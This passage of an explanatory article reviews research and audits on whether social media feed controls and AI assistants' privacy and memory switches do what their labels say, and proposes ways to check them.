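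"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Mozilla's figures show a real effect, though a weak one for most of the buttons. This contradicts its conclusion that people are right to feel that the controls don't change their recommendations at all.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result. Each of their automated accounts watched 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, then repeatedly tried to remove that topic from its recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video while it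 plays.

Differences in how the two tests were run could explain why the same button prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations in one and removed 88% in the other. The automated accounts pressed it repeatedly on a single topic and did nothing to undermine it, while Mozilla's volunteers could reject one video and then watch something similar, or use YouTube's own buttons as well. Mozilla also looked for videos similar to one that a volunteer had rejected, whereas Liu and colleagues counted videos from a list of channels on the topic.

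Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the US. Forty-four percent didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Those who knew about the buttons thought "Don't recommend channel" was more effective, which contradicts the researchers' own test but agrees with Mozilla's. Both tests could be right, because blocking a channel should help someone who is annoyed by one creator but won't do much for someone who is tired of a subject that dozens of channels cover.

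In a newer audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok, which relies heavily on what people watch. They had automated accounts watch every video they came across on a topic, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts. Because the copies started with the same history, the researchers could compare what happened when one copy behaved differently from another.

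In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching cooking videos, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from the share for an account with no known interests. The team then did 15 runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting. In 10 of them, the "Not interested" button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did.

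Some accounts later went back to watching the topic. It returned to their feeds in 11 of the 15 runs where the account had only skipped videos, and in five of the 15 where it had used the button. The accounts had given TikTok a new reason to show the topic, so this doesn't show that the button's effect wears off by itself. A person who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, or may have been too tired to scroll. Users can't tell from the words "Not interested" whether the button or their later viewing takes priority.

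### Building a feed, or searching for a switch

On Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, people outside the company can now build and share feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that Bluesky has tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. Tools such as Skyfeed and Graze let people select a feed's posts by topic, keyword or author.

*Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* describes a prototype called PILOT that makes this easier. Users choose where posts come from, which words or authors to filter out, and what to move up or down. Each post gets a score that falls as the post ages and changes by the weight the user assigned. Someone who adds 4 points to posts that mention "HCI", for example, can open a panel and see those 4 points in the score of each matching post.

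All seven people who tried PILOT reported a greater sense of agency, and three said that seeing immediate changes in the feed encouraged them to keep using it. The study had no random version for comparison, so these reports alone can't show that the controls worked. The score breakdown is better evidence because users can check it against the posts they see.

Most people won't want to build every feed they read, and Hsu's 2024 dissertation found that users don't want direct control over everything. A bigger worry is when people do want a setting and the design makes it hard to use. In *Clicks, Screens, and Control*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined seven privacy and safety tasks that teenagers might attempt on four social media platforms, counting the clicks and screens each one required. They found that safety settings often appear to offer control but are hard to use and easy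 to get around. The study was an expert evaluation, so it doesn't measure how often teenagers fail at these tasks.

Vaccaro went on to study other features that might offer less control than they seem to. After finding in 2020 that appeals didn't make moderation seem fairer, she and three co-authors studied "contestability", or giving users a say in how platforms make decisions, the next year. Vaccaro reports in her dissertation that people need a lot of support to do this, including representation and help making their case, and that platforms don't provide it. In 2022 she, Mary Anne Smart and Dhruv Sood published a paper on the risks of "privacy theater", measures that make people feel protected without giving them much protection. It concerned differential privacy, which adds random noise to data or statistics to hide individuals' information.

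### Can a false control ever be justified?

In 2013 Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan discussed "benevolent deception", which Hsu and colleagues describe as deception that the user would want. A player might be glad to believe in a fake power-up because it makes a game more fun. A button that does nothing at a pedestrian crossing may give people a sense of control with little downside.

Medicine has had a similar debate. The American Medical Association's guidelines prohibit placebo treatment without the patient's informed consent. Patients may be less strict. In a 2013 survey, 76% of participants accepted a placebo if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% said placebos were never acceptable.

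Hsu and colleagues argue that placebo controls in feeds are "rarely ethical". People use social media for many purposes, so a single deception is unlikely to suit them all. Many also get their news there, and a false popularity slider could mislead them about which views are widely shared.

The researchers do allow for exceptions. If someone with an eating disorder keeps searching for dieting videos and asks for more, the platform might secretly ignore the request. Or it might tell someone who has been scrolling through bad news for hours that there are no new posts. The researchers argue that both users would endorse the deception for the sake of their own health.

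The goal in these examples is reasonable, but the platform could usually pursue it openly. It could tell the first person that it limits dieting videos and suggest a break to the second. Someone in distress will sometimes get around an open restriction. But a secret restriction requires the platform to diagnose people correctly from their browsing, and anyone it misjudged wouldn't know to complain. Asking users in advance avoids much of this problem. They could choose a setting that hides dieting videos even if they later ask for them.

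### What the law requires

Hsu and colleagues explain that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law in the US, treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is "material", meaning important enough to affect their choices or behavior. Facebook offered settings that seemed to restrict information to friends, but it still shared that information with outside apps those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

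A popularity slider that shuffles posts would probably mislead reasonable people. Its label is arguably material too, because it affects their behavior by leading them to move the slider, whether or not they end up happier. Hsu and colleagues argue that their results strengthen the case, because expectations seem to affect how people judge a feed, but the effect is so small that this adds little. The small effect matters more when regulators decide which cases to pursue. The commission also considers whether a design has caused "substantial injury", and enjoying a feed slightly more because of a false label would be a weak example.

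The European Union restricts designs that impair people's ability to make free and informed decisions. Its Digital Services Act also requires platforms to explain the main factors behind the recommendations in their feeds and give users options to change them. The largest platforms must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests. They must also undergo independent audits every year.

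These audits don't always establish that the options work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the first audit reports for YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in 2024. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors described checking that users could find and change their feed option, but a slider that only shuffled posts would pass that check.

YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an influence. The public report didn't give the size of that influence. A random slider also changes the feed, so such a comparison is only useful if the auditor checks that the change matches the label.

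TikTok's auditors wrote that they couldn't get enough evidence to tell whether its options had worked properly throughout the period. Solarova and colleagues point out that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube received positive ones without published statistics supporting them. If that pattern continued, platforms would have little reason to welcome a demanding auditor. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential parts may describe further tests.

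### A standard that someone could check

The studies of placebo controls and real settings suggest four questions to ask about any control setting. These questions are inferred from the studies' results, and none of the researchers tested them together as a standard.

1. Does the label state what will change, and for how long? People in the 2020 Facebook study used settings readily but often misunderstood them.
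2. Can the user see that the change matches the label? Seeing that something changed is not enough, because the random sliders also brought up different posts.
3. Does the choice persist until the user changes it? Facebook's chronological feed, for example, used to switch itself back without some users realizing.
4. Can an outsider show that the setting does better than a random version? This is the comparison that satisfaction ratings failed to make.

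A popularity slider with seven positions is easy to compare with a random version. Suppose an auditor sets it to the most popular seventh of posts and looks at 20 of them. With a working slider, all 20 should come from that seventh. A random slider would produce about three on average, and the chance of it producing 10 or more is roughly one in 6,000. The auditor needs to know how popular all the available posts are, which is one reason researchers need access to platforms' data.

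TikTok's "Not interested" option has a worse label, because users can't tell from it how widely the option applies or what happens if they later watch something similar. The option also takes some effort to find, since users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold on a video.

A user might well notice the button's effect. In the first cooking test by Kaplan and colleagues, about 61 in every 200 videos were about cooking when accounts kept watching them, compared with fewer than 10 when accounts used the button. But the user wouldn't know how much of that drop skipping alone would have caused. It is also uncertain whether the effect lasts, since the topic came back in a third of the runs when the accounts resumed watching.

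The audit also shows that outsiders can test the option, though doing so takes considerable skill. The team had to intercept the app's traffic and work out how it reported viewing to TikTok. Their copied accounts would also allow a good random comparison. Researchers could press "Not interested" on cooking videos in one copy and equally often on randomly chosen videos in another. If the number of cooking videos fell by the same amount in both, the button would not be doing what people expect.

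The same standard applies to AI assistants, for instance to a switch meant to keep a user's conversations out of the training data for future models. A label such as "Help improve our service" would be too vague. A better one would mention training and make clear whether the choice covers past conversations and what exceptions, if any, apply.

The user can't tell whether this setting works, because the assistant's replies look the same whether or not the company keeps the conversation for training. The user can check that the switch is still off a month later, but this shows only that the company stored the choice, not that it followed it.

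An outside auditor would need access to the company's training data. The auditor could open many accounts, turn training off in half of them at random, and type a different made-up phrase into each. If the switch worked, only phrases from the accounts that allowed training would appear in the data. If the company ignored the switch or applied it at random, phrases from both groups would appear about equally often. Without access to the data, the auditor could try to get a later model to repeat the phrases, but a model might not repeat text it was trained on.

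A memory switch, meant to stop an assistant from using earlier conversations, is easier for a user to test. They could mention an invented pet by name, turn memory off, and ask about the pet in a new conversation. If the assistant gives the pet's name, the switch has failed. Even if it doesn't, the company might still have the name on file, so a label saying that the data is deleted would also need an outside check.
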